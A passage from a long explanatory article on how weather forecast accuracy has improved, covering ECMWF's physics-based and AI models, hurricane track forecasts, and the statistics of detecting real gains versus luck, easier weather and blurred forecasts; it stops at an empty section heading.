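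The same table includes the centre's regional model for North America, the Limited-area Fine-mesh Model. The centre made its last major change to that model in 1981. Over the next 12 years, the model's S1 score improved by 3% for sea-level pressure and 11% for the 500 hPa height. The global model, which the centre kept upgrading, improved by 31% on both. Since the two models forecast the same weather, most of the global model's gain must have come from the upgrades.

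### One day in ten years, and one day in three

The rule fits the northern hemisphere in the 1990s well. Simmons and Hollingsworth found that ECMWF's four- and five-day forecasts in 2001 were about as accurate as its three- and four-day forecasts had been a decade earlier, for both 500 hPa height and sea-level pressure. Mass recalls that even in the mid-1990s, responsible forecasters would have smirked at a forecast for more than four or five days ahead.

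Forecasts for the southern hemisphere gained a day in three years, but they had more room to improve. In the early 1980s, a three-day forecast for the southern hemisphere was only slightly better than a five-day forecast for the northern, and a five-day forecast was only slightly better than a northern seven-day one. Most of the southern hemisphere is ocean, with few observations from balloons, ships or aircraft, so forecasts there started from a poor analysis. By 2001, southern forecasts were only a little worse than northern ones at the same lead time, and Bauer and colleagues describe the two hemispheres as almost equal in 2015. Over the whole period, southern forecasts therefore gained almost two days more than northern ones.

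The change is clearest in one-day forecasts, because errors in the analysis have had little time to grow. The table gives the average error in ECMWF's one-day forecasts of the 500 hPa height.

| Region | Year to August 1997 | Year to August 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Northern hemisphere | 13.4 m | 9.1 m |
| Southern hemisphere | 19.7 m | 10.7 m |

A single radiosonde typically measures this height with an error of about 10 m. Simmons and Hollingsworth estimated that ECMWF's analyses had become considerably more accurate than that, which is possible because an analysis combines many observations with a forecast.

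These figures come from checking forecasts against ECMWF's own analyses. Errors against radiosondes also fell sharply in the southern hemisphere, so the improvement did not come only from the forecasts and analyses becoming more alike. The Met Office and the US centre also improved rapidly there in the same years. By 2001, the Met Office's southern forecasts were still clearly behind ECMWF's but much better than ECMWF's had been four years earlier.

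Progress has not always been visible from year to year. Northern forecasts did relatively poorly in the year to August 1999, at both the Met Office and ECMWF. At the end of 2009, the AC of ECMWF's northern forecasts stopped rising for more than three years. Thorpe, Bauer and colleagues (2013), in *An evaluation of recent performance of ECMWF's forecasts*, found this puzzling because ECMWF had introduced several upgrades in that period, each of which had improved the forecasts in tests. They considered it a pause rather than a plateau in skill, and pointed to changes in how predictable the atmosphere was and to the properties of the score. Errors fell again afterwards, which supports their view.

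### Where the gains came from

A better model or a better analysis can improve forecasts. The analysis can improve through more observations or better use of the same ones. In the late 1990s, better use of satellite data mattered most.

By then, according to White and colleagues, the US centre had already been using winds estimated from moving clouds since 1967 and satellite temperature soundings since 1969. The soundings were hard to use well. A satellite measures radiation from a thick layer of air, and the US satellite service converted those measurements into temperature profiles by comparing them statistically with nearby radiosondes. The analysis then used the profiles almost as if they came from a balloon, so it also took in any errors the conversion had added. In the 1990s, centres began to assimilate the raw radiances without this conversion.

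ECMWF introduced 4D-Var in November 1997, and its forecasts improved rapidly afterwards. The method accounts for the exact time of each observation and uses the model to spread information from it, so a series of satellite passes can correct winds that no instrument measured. ECMWF then began using radiances from a new generation of microwave sounders and wind speeds over the sea. These changes improved forecasts more in the southern hemisphere than in the northern, partly because microwave radiances are easier to interpret over water than over land.

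Simmons and Hollingsworth checked how much of the improvement these changes explained. Before ECMWF introduces an upgrade, it runs it in parallel with the existing system and measures the difference. The two researchers used the measured gains from every major upgrade between November 1997 and November 2000 to calculate what the one-day errors should have been each year. The results closely matched the actual errors in both hemispheres, so the upgrades account for almost all of the improvement in one-day forecasts in those years.

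Over a longer period and at longer lead times, the model seems to have mattered more. Källén and Magnusson (2013), in *Factors influencing skill improvements in the ECMWF forecasting system*, divided three decades of gains among the model, data assimilation and the number of observations. They used the error-growth equation with Dalcher and Kalnay's extra term for model error, and forecasts from ERA-Interim, the reanalysis before ERA5. Because the ERA-Interim system was fixed, its forecasts could improve only through better observations. They concluded that model improvements had contributed most, better starting states a great deal around 2000, and additional observations less.

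All of the ERA-Interim forecasts come from the satellite era, so the comparison measures the effect of adding more satellites to a system that already had some. It doesn't show that satellites are unimportant. It also covers only the middle of the atmosphere outside the tropics. The split between model and assimilation is somewhat artificial, because 4D-Var uses the model to interpret observations, so a better model produces a better analysis.

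Much of the improvement in models came from finer grids. The first US global model, in 1974, had nine layers and points 2.5 degrees (about 280 km) apart. Its successor in 1980 had 12 layers and a resolution equivalent to 375 km, but used a more efficient method of calculation. By 2018 the US model had 64 layers and a resolution of 13 km. Halving the grid spacing takes about eight times as much arithmetic, because there are twice as many points in each horizontal direction and the time steps must be half as long. With the added layers, the same forecast therefore takes about 130,000 times as much arithmetic at the 2018 resolution as at the 1980 one, before any improvement in the physics. Faster computers made this possible. The US weather services' machine of 1955 could do about a thousand calculations per second, and ECMWF's can now do 30 million billion.

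Haiden marks several upgrades on a chart of ECMWF's five-day temperature forecasts at 850 hPa, about 1.5 km up. They include 4D-Var in 1997 and finer grids of 40 km in 2000, 25 km in 2006 and 9 km in 2016. The chart also marks the introduction in June 2010 of the Ensemble of Data Assimilations, a set of parallel analyses used to estimate how uncertain the background forecast is on a particular day. The system can then give the background less weight over a developing storm than in a quiet high, so ensembles have improved single forecasts too. We can't tell from the chart how much each change contributed, because ECMWF usually introduces a new grid together with changes to the physics and the assimilation.

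### Temperature, cloud and rain near the ground

The error in those 850 hPa temperature forecasts has fallen by 40% since 1985. Haiden reports that the error for temperature two metres above the ground, also forecast five days ahead, fell by 25% in 30 years. The average reduction is about 1.3% a year aloft and 1% a year at the surface.

Part of this gap may come from how centres check surface forecasts. They compare a model's average over a grid box with a thermometer reading at one point, and no improvement in a global model will remove that mismatch. Suppose the mismatch is typically 1.5 °C and the forecast's own error is 2.5 °C. If the two are unrelated, the measured error is √(1.5² + 2.5²), or 2.9 °C. Cutting the forecast's own error by 40%, to 1.5 °C, reduces the measured error by only 27%, to 2.1 °C. Haiden and colleagues give this mismatch as one reason why surface variables appear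 to improve more slowly than upper-air ones.

Surface temperature forecasts also have errors that a better forecast of the large-scale flow can't fix. In the US Midwest, Haiden found that errors at 850 hPa accounted for almost 60% of the variation in surface temperature errors ten days ahead. In Siberia at short lead times, they accounted for almost none of it. Cold air there often sits near the ground beneath warmer air, so the surface temperature has little to do with the air 1.5 km up. Fifty years of progress in upper-air forecasts has therefore helped surface temperature forecasts more in some places than in others, and more at long lead times than at short ones.

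Some of the remaining surface errors are fairly easy to reduce. The German weather service forecasts surface temperature more accurately than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble up to four days ahead, although ECMWF leads in most upper-air comparisons. Haiden attributes most of the German advantage to adaptive parameter tuning, which adjusts uncertain values in the model to reduce surface errors. ECMWF is developing its own version, which adjusts values such as how readily plants release water. It expects the upgrade planned for 2027 to bring a major improvement in surface temperature forecasts.

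Other variables have a more uneven record. After an upgrade in 2021, ECMWF's forecasts more often showed skies as either mostly clear or mostly overcast. The random error in total cloud cover increased and had not come down again as of September 2025. But the same upgrade improved forecasts of sunlight, which are useful to solar power companies, because changes in cloud thickness compensated for changes in how much sky the clouds covered.

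Forecasts of rain three to four days ahead got worse after 2022 and then recovered. ERA5 forecasts, which always use the same model, showed a similar decline and recovery, so the weather probably caused much of the change. ECMWF's Technical Advisory Committee, which represents the national weather services that use the forecasts, said in October 2025 that scores for heavy summer rain in Europe seemed to be starting to improve after being "relatively stagnant for some time". Summer downpours usually come from thunderstorms too small for a global model to represent directly, so half a century of progress in forecasting highs and lows has improved forecasts of downpours less than forecasts of winter storms.

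### Fewer large errors

Very bad forecasts of surface temperature have become rarer too. Five days ahead, the share of ensemble forecasts with a CRPS above 5 °C has fallen from about 7% to 3% in 20 years. Large errors are about twice as common in winter as in summer, but this difference is shrinking. For wind, where the threshold is 4 metres per second, the share has fallen from just under 4% to 3% in recent years.

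The latest drop came with the November 2024 upgrade of the IFS. According to ECMWF's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the upgrade improved the ensemble's upper-air scores more than any other since 2011. The advisory committee made a slightly weaker claim, calling it the largest gain since an upgrade "several years ago". Several changes contributed. ECMWF began to use temperature readings from weather stations in its main atmospheric analysis, ran its parallel analyses on a finer grid, and changed how it represents uncertainty in the model's physics. It also added a simple representation of cities.

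The benefits were largest at short lead times. In the northern winter, the CRPS for surface temperature improved by 11% on day 1 but only 2% on day 10. Better knowledge of today's surface temperature improves tomorrow's forecast but helps little after a week. The gain for wind forecasts, which benefited from the wider ensemble spread, shrank less, from 12% on day 1 to 6% on day 10.

Even this upgrade made some forecasts worse. ECMWF compared the new ensemble with the old one for many combinations of variable, height, region and lead time, and found better CRPS values in 73% of them. Results in the tropics were mixed, partly because some of the changes interacted badly. Upgrades that users experience as improvements usually make many forecasts slightly better and a smaller number worse.

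### After day 10

At longer lead times, improvements are smaller and harder to detect. ECMWF compares its ensemble with forecasts from ERA5, which it converts into probabilities using their recent errors. By this measure, the ensemble reached its highest skill so far at day 5 after the November 2024 upgrade. At day 10, skill varied more from year to year and had recently dipped, so part of the rise was a recovery from that dip. Of the variables ECMWF tracked, only the 500 hPa height reached a new high.

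ECMWF reports that forecast skill is still rising for week 2, but *Newsletter No. 187* (2026) describes the trend for weeks 3 and 4 as only marginally significant. In the same issue, the advisory committee says that forecasts of unusually warm summer weather and unusually cold winter weather have not yet shown a robust increase in skill in weeks 3 and 4. Haiden found some skill in forecasts of extreme warmth as far ahead as week 5, but no clear trend since 2020. As lead time increased, skill fell most steeply between week 2 and the period half a week later.

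The AI Weather Quest has tested whether machine learning can improve forecasts made three and four weeks in advance. In the two rounds between September 2025 and February 2026, 42 teams entered 74 models. The models improved on physics-based forecasts most clearly for rain. For temperature and pressure, the only gains came from statistically correcting existing forecasts. Many of the best entries combined machine learning with a physics-based forecast, and the organisers found that climatology was still hard to beat at this range. Two seasons are a short test, but the results so far give little reason to extend the one-day-per-decade rule to weeks 3 and 4.

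### AI weather models

AI models went from experiments to daily use in about two years. In early trials, ECMWF staff trained a network on ERA5 to predict the 500 hPa height on a grid with points about 500 km apart. Pinnington lists a series of much more detailed models in 2023, including ClimaX from Microsoft in January and FengWu from a Chinese group in April. FengWu improved on GraphCast at longer lead times. ECMWF began running AI models alongside the IFS in 2023 and put the AIFS into operation in 2025.

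In an evaluation published in September 2025, Haiden and colleagues found that the best AI models led the IFS by about a third of a day in upper-air forecasts for the northern hemisphere. The IFS led the other physics-based models by a similar amount. At one day per decade, a third of a day is a little over three years of progress. The advantage looks larger when measured by error. The AIFS had 10% lower error than the IFS for 850 hPa temperature at day 5, and the IFS would need eight years to match that at its past rate of improvement of 1.3% a year. The two estimates need not agree, because the variables and scores are not identical, but they differ by enough to suggest that temperature forecasts aloft have gained less than a day per decade.

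Haiden puts the AIFS's advantage for surface temperature at 10 to 15%, which is equivalent to more than a decade of past progress. ECMWF's annual report gives gains of up to 20% for the ensemble version. For rain, the improvement is about 10% in the medium range, which ECMWF equates to half a day to a day of lead time.

In winter, the AIFS ensemble also typically makes 10 to 20% fewer large errors in surface temperature than the IFS ensemble, and occasionally half as many. Successive AIFS forecasts for the same day are steadier too. In the winter of 2025–26, those for temperature at 850 hPa jumped back and forth about 20% less than the IFS forecasts did. Someone who checks the forecast every day before an event would notice this, although steady forecasts can still be wrong.

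The AIFS forecasts surface temperature less accurately than the IFS in mountainous areas. Its grid points are 31 km apart, compared with 9 km for the IFS, so it cannot represent narrow valleys. Its advantage elsewhere comes partly from the physics-based system. Haiden found that the AIFS ensemble improved short-range forecasts of surface temperature even where it did not improve forecasts of the temperature aloft, and noted that it had been trained on ECMWF's analyses of the land surface.

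The AI models' lead is also not permanent, because they stay fixed after training unless they are retrained, while ECMWF keeps upgrading the IFS. The IFS is now slightly more skilful in the upper air than Pangu-Weather, which ECMWF also runs. Haiden and colleagues found that the gap between AI and physics-based models tended to narrow unless developers retrained the AI models on newer analyses. The advisory committee likewise noted a small decrease in the skill of the AIFS and similar models over the 12 months to October 2025. Every IFS upgrade also changes the analyses the AI models start from, so they may need retraining just to keep up.

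ECMWF upgraded both systems on 12 May 2026. The new version of the IFS analyses the atmosphere, ocean and sea ice together, so an observation of one can correct the others. According to ECMWF (2026), it also has a revised treatment of thunderstorms and showers, which makes it less likely to leave heavy rain stuck in one place. Earlier versions often kept showers that formed over a warm sea too close to the coast, or showers that formed on a slope too close to the hills. In the new version, such rain moves further inland and downwind (ECMWF, 2026). Systems that statistically correct the model's rainfall had to be recalibrated because they had been fitted to the old version's errors.

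ECMWF expected this upgrade to substantially improve forecasts of humidity and cloud, which had gained little from the previous upgrade, but expected no major change in surface temperature. Much of the science came from a version that Chevallier, Clare and Lang (2026) describe as the basis for ERA6, the successor to ERA5. Future AI models could therefore be trained on analyses made with a better model.

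The second version of the AIFS, introduced on the same day, added forecasts of ocean waves and snow cover. The single-forecast version predicts medium-range wave conditions substantially better than the new IFS, and its snow cover is closer to observations. ECMWF changed the ensemble version's training so that it learns from errors at several spatial scales, and put limits on variables to keep them physically consistent. ECMWF's announcement gave no overall percentage for the improvement in either system. Half a year is also too short to compare the upgrades with the long-term record, because a single unusual winter can hide several years of progress.

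### Hurricanes

In the 1970s, the US National Hurricane Center's official three-day forecasts for the Atlantic misplaced a storm's centre by an average of about 380 nautical miles (700 km). By 2000–2005 the average track error was about 160 nautical miles (300 km), a reduction of 58%. Forecasters in the 1970s relied mainly on statistical methods based on how earlier storms had moved. Forecasters now use those methods mostly as a baseline for judging skill, because global and regional models can predict the winds that steer each storm.

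By 2019, three-day hurricane forecasts were more accurate than one-day forecasts had been 40 years earlier, a gain of more than two days of lead time. Useful warning can come much earlier for individual storms. Bauer and colleagues point out that forecasts captured Hurricane Sandy's unusual path in October 2012 eight days ahead. Sandy turned west into the US coast, whereas most storms at that latitude move out to sea, so a forecast based on past tracks would have been badly wrong.

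In ECMWF's 2025 evaluation, its physics-based forecasts of tropical cyclones worldwide had an average three-day position error of just under 150 km, the lowest so far. This figure is not directly comparable with the official Atlantic errors because it covers a model's forecasts in all oceans. The advantage over ERA5 forecasts had been roughly constant for several years, so part of the improvement came from storms that were easier to predict. There was no such improvement at five days.

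AI models have further improved track forecasts. The AIFS has substantially smaller position errors than the IFS. The National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025 and ranks Google DeepMind's hurricane model among its best tools. AFP reported in November 2026 that the DeepMind model's three-day forecasts were, on average, as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models. By the one-day-per-decade rule, that gain equals ten years of progress. The hurricane specialist Michael Lowry found that the model's track forecasts were also better than the center's official ones in the 2026 season up to 6 September, by up to 30% at five days. A partial season contains few storms, and one with an unusual track can change the five-day average considerably, so the 30% is less certain than the gain at three days.

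A coarse model smooths out a hurricane's strongest winds, which blow in a ring around the eye that may be only tens of kilometres wide. ECMWF's forecasts of storm strength improved significantly relative to ERA5 after it refined its ensemble's grid from 18 to 9 km. The AIFS has a 31 km grid and was trained on analyses that already smooth the storm's core. It generally makes larger intensity errors than the IFS because it predicts storms that are too weak. DeepMind's model avoids much of this problem. By Lowry's account, its 2026 forecasts were about as accurate as the official ones on storm strength and more accurate on track.

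## Telling real improvement from easier weather, chance and blurred forecasts

Few changes to forecasting systems have as large an effect as DeepMind's hurricane model. ECMWF's *Significance of forecast scores* reports that dozens of contributions together improve the centre's scores by roughly 2% a year, and that a typical contribution improves them by about 0.5%. A difference that small can also come from a year of easy weather, luck, a model that predicts weaker storms, or a change in the data used to check the forecasts.

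### Easier weather

Some winters are easier to forecast than others. To allow for this, ECMWF also makes forecasts with an old, unchanged version of its system. In an easy year the old version's scores rise too, so the difference between the two versions' scores measures progress better than the new version's score alone.

Between 2001 and early 2013, the anomaly correlation (AC) of ECMWF's six-day forecasts of northern 500 hPa height rose by about 7.5% per decade. Thorpe and colleagues compared these forecasts with those from ERA-Interim, which ran ECMWF's early-2007 model version on a coarser grid. The AC of the ERA-Interim forecasts rose by about 1.5% per decade even though the system never changed, most likely because observations improved. By this estimate, about a fifth of the rise in the operational score would have happened without any upgrades to the forecasting system.

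The fixed system also helps to explain the apparent pause in progress after 2009. Its AC was unusually high from mid-2009 to mid-2011 and then dropped, while the operational AC stayed roughly level, so the operational forecasts were still improving relative to the fixed ones. During those two years, pressure was often high over the Arctic and low further south, which produced large and persistent anomalies. With the values typical of six-day forecasts at the time (an error of 53 m and anomalies of 94 m), a 3 m increase in the anomalies was enough to raise the AC by one percentage point with no change in the error. The root-mean-square error (RMSE) kept falling for most of the pause.

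This control is imperfect because the same weather affects the two systems' scores differently. ERA-Interim was less accurate, so the same 3 m increase raised its AC by 1.3 points. In such a year, the gap between the systems would narrow slightly even if neither changed. ERA-Interim also could not respond to some changes in the observing system, so part of the newer system's apparent improvement over it comes from new instruments.

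ECMWF later switched to ERA5 as its reference. Haiden, Janousek and Hersbach compared it with ERA-Interim in *ERA5 aids in forecast performance monitoring*, using the errors of five-day temperature forecasts near the ground. ERA-Interim captured 80% of the day-to-day variance in those errors, and ERA5 captured 88%. The 12% that ERA5 missed still corresponds to swings about a third as large as the original ones (√0.12 ≈ 0.35). ERA5 is ageing too, since ECMWF stopped using its model version for daily forecasts in November 2016.

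A persistence forecast is a simpler control. In their 2025 evaluation, Haiden and colleagues found that errors in six-day forecasts of 500 hPa height were the lowest so far in both hemispheres. The weather in the southern hemisphere had become slightly more persistent, which probably helped. In the northern hemisphere persistence forecasts had got worse, so the improvement there is more convincing.

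Trials that run the old and new systems on the same dates avoid the problem of easier weather. The improvements measured in such trials accounted for almost all of the fall in ECMWF's one-day errors in the late 1990s, so Simmons and Hollingsworth ruled out unusually predictable weather as the main cause. Their check covers only one-day forecasts, which luck affects least.

### Luck in a test

Even two runs of the same system on the same dates give different scores, because tiny differences grow as a forecast runs. ECMWF measured this with 1,885 pairs of forecasts over two and a half years. The runs in each pair differed only in the order in which the computer added some numbers, which changed the rounding. In one month, the altered runs' five-day errors were 0.7 m (about 2%) larger, and in another month they were 0.4 m smaller.

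Testing for a real improvement starts with pairing. Five-day errors in 500 hPa height vary from about 20 m in summer to 65 m in winter, which would hide a small gain. Researchers therefore subtract the old system's error from the new system's error for each start time. If the average difference is d, the standard deviation of the differences is s and the number of pairs is n, the test statistic is

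z = d / (k × s/√n)

If the two systems are equally good, z falls outside ±1.96 in 5% of tests. Researchers call a z outside that range significant at the 95% level.

The factor k corrects for the correlation between forecasts started close together. The errors of forecasts started 12 hours apart have a correlation of 0.76, since a spell of hard-to-predict weather affects many forecasts in a row. Pairing reduces the correlation to 0.15, but that is still enough for chance differences to pass the uncorrected test too often. ECMWF recommends a k of 1.22 for forecasts started every 12 hours and 1.07 for forecasts started daily. With a k of 1.22, the 60 forecasts in a month count as about 40 independent ones (60/1.22²).

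ECMWF also tested a real change by leaving out data from one of seven similar satellite instruments that measure temperature. Over the whole period, the five-day error rose by 0.18 m, or about 0.5%. With an s of 1.77 m, this gives a z of 3.6, so the instrument was clearly useful. But in 9 of the 31 months, leaving it out made no difference or appeared to improve the forecasts.

### How long a 1% gain takes to detect

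Luck has a larger effect at longer lead times. The table gives estimates of how many days of testing, with two forecasts a day, are needed for a 1% reduction in error to be statistically significant. The values of s come from ECMWF's two nearly identical runs. The typical error at day 5 is calculated from ECMWF's sample sizes, and those at days 3, 7 and 10 are rough assumptions.

| Lead time | Typical error | s | Days of testing |
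|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 18 m | 0.48 m | 20 |
| 5 days | 37 m | 1.62 m | 54 |
| 7 days | 64 m | 3.63 m | 90 |
| 10 days | 95 m | 8.30 m | 220 |

Detecting a 1% gain therefore takes about three weeks of testing at day 3 and seven months at day 10. From day 3 to day 10, the typical error grows about fivefold, but the variation due to chance grows 17-fold.

Even after testing for this long, a true 1% gain has only an even chance of reaching significance, because the measured gain is as likely to be below 1% as above it. Raising the chance to 80% takes twice as long, or about six weeks at day 3 and more than 14 months at day 10. The variation also depends on the forecasting system. Later tests on a finer grid gave an s of 3.16 m at day 5, which would almost quadruple the testing time at that lead time.

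Detecting a typical change of 0.5% at day 5 takes 424 forecasts, or 212 days at two a day. Starting forecasts two days apart removes the correlation between them and cuts the number needed to 286, but the test then takes 572 days. At the time, ECMWF required about six months of tests. Even a full year was too short to tell a 0.2% improvement at day 5 from a 0.2% deterioration, so a centre could adopt some slightly harmful changes without noticing.

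AI models often show gains large enough to pass these tests quickly. Rasp and colleagues compared Google's WeatherNext 3 with ECMWF's AI ensemble over six weeks in July and August 2026. In the upper air, WeatherNext 3 was about 10% better on average for forecasts up to a week ahead. With only 84 forecasts, two runs of the same physics-based system could differ by about 2% at day 10 by chance, and two unrelated models could differ by more. Rasp and colleagues warn against reading too much into the smaller differences. The six weeks also included no northern winter storms.

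### Reading a scorecard

Centres often summarise a test in a scorecard, a large table of coloured cells. ECMWF's scorecard for the second version of the AIFS compares it with the previous version on forecasts from January to March 2026. The rows list variables at different heights, and the columns list regions and measures. Each box contains ten small cells covering lead times from one to ten days.

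Blue means the new version is better and red means it is worse, with stronger colours for larger percentage differences. Grey marks differences that are not significant at the 95% level, and a frame marks those significant at the 99.7% level. Purple marks stronger anomalies and green marks weaker ones.

The scorecard can hold well over a thousand cells for RMSE against analyses alone. If the two versions were equally good, more than 50 of them would still be coloured on average. They would probably cluster, because a lucky forecast of one storm improves several variables, heights and lead times at once. In ECMWF's test of nearly identical systems, chance produced changes that looked consistent over three or four forecast days.

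ECMWF estimated that medium-range scores outside the tropics amount to only about four independent tests per experiment, one for each hemisphere at days 3–6 and one for each at days 7–10. If the changes being tested have no real effect, the chance of at least one false positive in N independent tests at the 95% level is 1 − 0.95^N. That is 19% for one experiment, 34% for two and 46% for three.

The Šidák correction keeps the overall chance of a false positive at 5% by testing each score at a confidence level of 0.95^(1/N), where N is the number of independent tests. For four tests the level is 98.7%, which raises the threshold for z from 1.96 to 2.49 and requires about 60% more forecasts. The scorecard's 99.7% level is strict enough for about 17 independent tests. Because N has to be estimated, choosing a few main scores before the experiment starts is safer. On a finished scorecard, framed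 blue cells across both hemispheres and many lead times are much better evidence than one blue patch over Europe.

### Blurred forecasts

A significant reduction in error can still be misleading if the new model simply predicts weaker weather. Suppose a storm is equally likely to bring 10 mm of rain to town A or to neighbouring town B, but not both. The table gives the sum of the squared errors in the two towns.

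| Forecast | Storm hits A | Storm hits B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mm in A, none in B | 0 | 200 | 100 |
| No rain in either town | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 mm in both towns | 50 | 50 | 50 |

If the storm hits B, the first forecast counts as wrong twice, for predicting rain in A and for missing it in B. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. On average, the forecast of a storm scores no better than a forecast of no rain. A forecast of 5 mm in both towns scores best, even though that outcome never happens. If the drains overflow at 8 mm, that forecast would never give a warning.

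A model can lower its RMSE just by forecasting weaker anomalies, and the formulas for error and correlation show by how much. If a model with realistic anomalies multiplies them all by its AC, its RMSE falls to √((1 + AC)/2) times the old value. The reduction is 1.5% at an AC of 0.94, 5% at 0.8 and 11% at 0.6. RMSE could therefore fall by 10% at day 8 or 9 without the forecasts containing any new information about the weather, but most of a 10% reduction at day 5 must be real improvement.

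Weakening all forecast anomalies equally can lower the RMSE but leaves the AC unchanged, so researchers can detect this simplest kind of blur by checking both scores. But a model can also improve its AC by removing only small, unpredictable features, as averaging an ensemble does. Researchers therefore also measure how much energy the forecast winds contain in features of each size.

The WMO is supporting a comparison of physics-based, AI and hybrid models that includes this check. *WP-MIP* (McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026) describes the first results. Eleven centres have contributed forecasts for 2024, and the main test uses 122 ten-day forecasts started three days apart. At day 10, most physics-based models had about the right amount of wind energy at each scale, but all the AI models had too little in features smaller than about 2,000 km, which the project calls "unphysical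 smoothing". Most of the AI models are trained to reduce squared error, which encourages this smoothing.

The China Meteorological Administration's AI model is the clearest example. Beyond day 7, it had the lowest RMSE of all for temperature about 5.5 km up, but it lacked energy even in features 8,000 km across. It had been fine-tuned to reduce errors as far ahead as day 10, which favours smooth forecasts. The German weather service's AI model, trained only on forecasts three hours ahead, kept more of its small-scale energy than the other AI models, but its errors grew faster. A ranking by RMSE alone would put the Chinese model first at long lead times partly because it blurs the most.

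Hybrid models are one response. Canada, Britain and ECMWF each steer a physics-based model towards an AI forecast for features larger than 2,000 to 2,500 km and let it produce the smaller features itself. This restored most of the missing energy, but the hybrids' RMSE was 0.1 to 0.2 °C higher than that of the AI models guiding them, apparently because of the double penalty. A forecast can have the right amount of energy and still put storms in the wrong places, so the energy check can't replace the error scores.

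Training an ensemble to minimise the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) also discourages blurring. In the example, an ensemble with the storm over A in one member and over B in the other has a CRPS of 2.5 mm in each town, while the forecast of 5 mm in both has a CRPS of 5 mm. However, an ensemble with the storm over both towns in one member and over neither in the other would also score 2.5 mm, because the score treats each town separately. Rasp and colleagues trained WeatherNext 3 in this way and report that the patterns in its forecasts are nevertheless largely realistic. The WMO comparison cannot yet test how well this works across models, because it has so far collected only single forecasts.

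### Checking against analyses or stations

A forecast scored against its own centre's analysis starts with a measured error of zero by definition. The WMO comparison reduces this advantage by scoring every model against analyses from five centres, weighted equally.

AI models add a further complication because most of them learned from ECMWF's analyses. The Canadian and American AI models made smaller errors on days 3 to 7 when they started from ECMWF's analyses instead of their own centres'. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues say this could mean that ECMWF's analyses are better, or that the AI models perform best on the kind of data they were trained on. The physics-based models also improved with ECMWF's analyses, and the German one became as accurate as ECMWF's. Since those models were not trained on ECMWF's data, at least part of the benefit probably comes from a better starting state.

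An upgrade can also change the analysis used to check the forecasts. The AIFS scorecard checks the new version against analyses from the new IFS and the old version against analyses from the old IFS. Some differences in the scores could therefore come from the analyses, which is why the scorecard shows results against observations separately. The November 2024 IFS upgrade had mixed results in the tropics, and these were likewise most apparent when the forecasts were checked against analyses.

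Observations are a more independent check than analyses, but their locations affect the result. In 1997, ECMWF's forecast errors in the southern hemisphere began to fall rapidly about six months earlier when measured against radiosondes than when measured against analyses. Simmons and Hollingsworth suggest that an upgrade in May mainly helped forecasts at lower latitudes, which would have affected the radiosonde scores more than the analysis scores.

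Haiden found that the mismatch between a station and a grid box accounts for most of the measured error in near-surface temperature forecasts at short lead times, while the forecast's own errors dominate later. The mismatch therefore obscures real improvements in station scores mainly in the first few days.

A model that learns from stations can reduce the mismatch. WeatherNext 3 uses details such as a site's elevation to predict the temperature there. To test it fairly, Rasp and colleagues kept 5% of the land stations out of its training. At those stations, its CRPS for temperature was up to 30% lower than its predecessor's at short lead times. When they checked its upper-air forecasts against analyses, it beat the same predecessor by only about 5% at medium range. Much of the 30% gain probably comes from better local detail, which matters to someone who wants the temperature at a particular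 place, but the 5% is a better guide to progress in predicting the large-scale weather.

### Record-breaking weather

Average scores mostly measure forecasts of ordinary weather. The 2026 review *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* describes a test in the United States in which data-driven models beat physics-based ones on average. But the data-driven models made most of their worst forecasts during cold waves, which the physics-based models predicted reasonably well. Record-breaking weather could be even harder for data-driven models, because their training data contain nothing as extreme for the same place and season.

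The first studies of such events disagreed. In 2024 Olivetti and Messori found AI models slightly better than physics-based ones for the most extreme 5% of heat and wind. Zhongwei Zhang and others concluded in 2026 that AI models were worse at predicting record heat, cold and wind. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed that the choice of score can reverse the ranking. It compared three AI models with ECMWF's physics-based single forecast on 708 start times in 2022, and defined a record as any value beyond the 1979–2017 extremes for the same place and month.

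The physics-based model tended to do best when they scored only the cases in which a record occurred. The AI models generally did better on scores that also counted false alarms. They predicted records too rarely and so mostly missed them, while the physics-based model predicted more records and mostly made false alarms. Suppose the record is 40 °C:

| Case | Squared error, record days only | Threshold-weighted squared error |
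|---|---|---|
| Forecast 39 °C, outcome 41 °C | 4 | 1 |
| Forecast 41 °C, outcome 39 °C | Not counted | 3 |

Models do better on the first score if they predict records too often, which is the forecaster's dilemma again. The second score penalises this false alarm three times as much as the equivalent miss, which helps models that rarely predict records. For a city deciding whether to open cooling centres, a miss could easily be the worse mistake.

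Most of the difference between the models came from predicting extremes too often or too rarely, and less came from how well they could tell when a record was more likely. Statistical correction can reduce the first kind of error. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) applied such a correction before scoring and found that two AI models, GraphCast and FuXi, were the most informative in most settings. The ranking hardly changed at thresholds as high as existing records. This result shows how well the models could do after correction, so it is less relevant to people who use the raw forecasts.

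Two studies from October 2026 compared ensembles instead. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, argue that single forecasts are a poor basis for comparison because an AI model trained on squared error predicts something close to an average, while a physics-based model predicts one possible outcome. They found that AI ensembles beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on record heat in every land region and at every lead time they tested, even after statistical correction of ECMWF's forecasts. The AI ensembles missed fewer records, and the results held against weather station observations. *Beyond the record* (2026) found a similar advantage beyond local records for most of the variables and lead times it examined.

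For record heat, the evidence now favours AI ensembles. But there are fewer independent events than records, because one heatwave can break records at hundreds of neighbouring grid points. Forecasts of heavy rain are even harder to assess. Rasp and colleagues stopped testing rain forecasts at 4 mm in six hours, because heavier falls were too rare to score reliably.

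## Converting a percentage gain into hours of lead time

Forecasters describe an improvement either as a percentage, such as 5% less error at day 6, or as extra lead time, such as six hours. Both numbers measure the gap between two curves of error against lead time, one for the old forecasts and one for the new. Converting one number into the other requires only the slope of the curve at that lead time.

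### Two gaps between two curves

On a chart of error against lead time, a better system's curve lies below the old one. The vertical gap between them is the difference in error at one lead time, usually given as a percentage. The horizontal gap is the extra lead time at which the new system's error has grown to the old system's level. Smith, Pope and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging short- and medium-range weather forecasting with machine learning*, define it by the condition

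new system's error at (t + gap) = old system's error at t

ECMWF's headline scores use the same idea but fix the level of skill instead of the lead time t.

The horizontal gap has the advantage of giving the same number of hours whether or not the errors are squared. Squaring nearly doubles a small percentage cut in root-mean-square error (RMSE), but the new curve still reaches the old level at the same lead time.

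### The conversion

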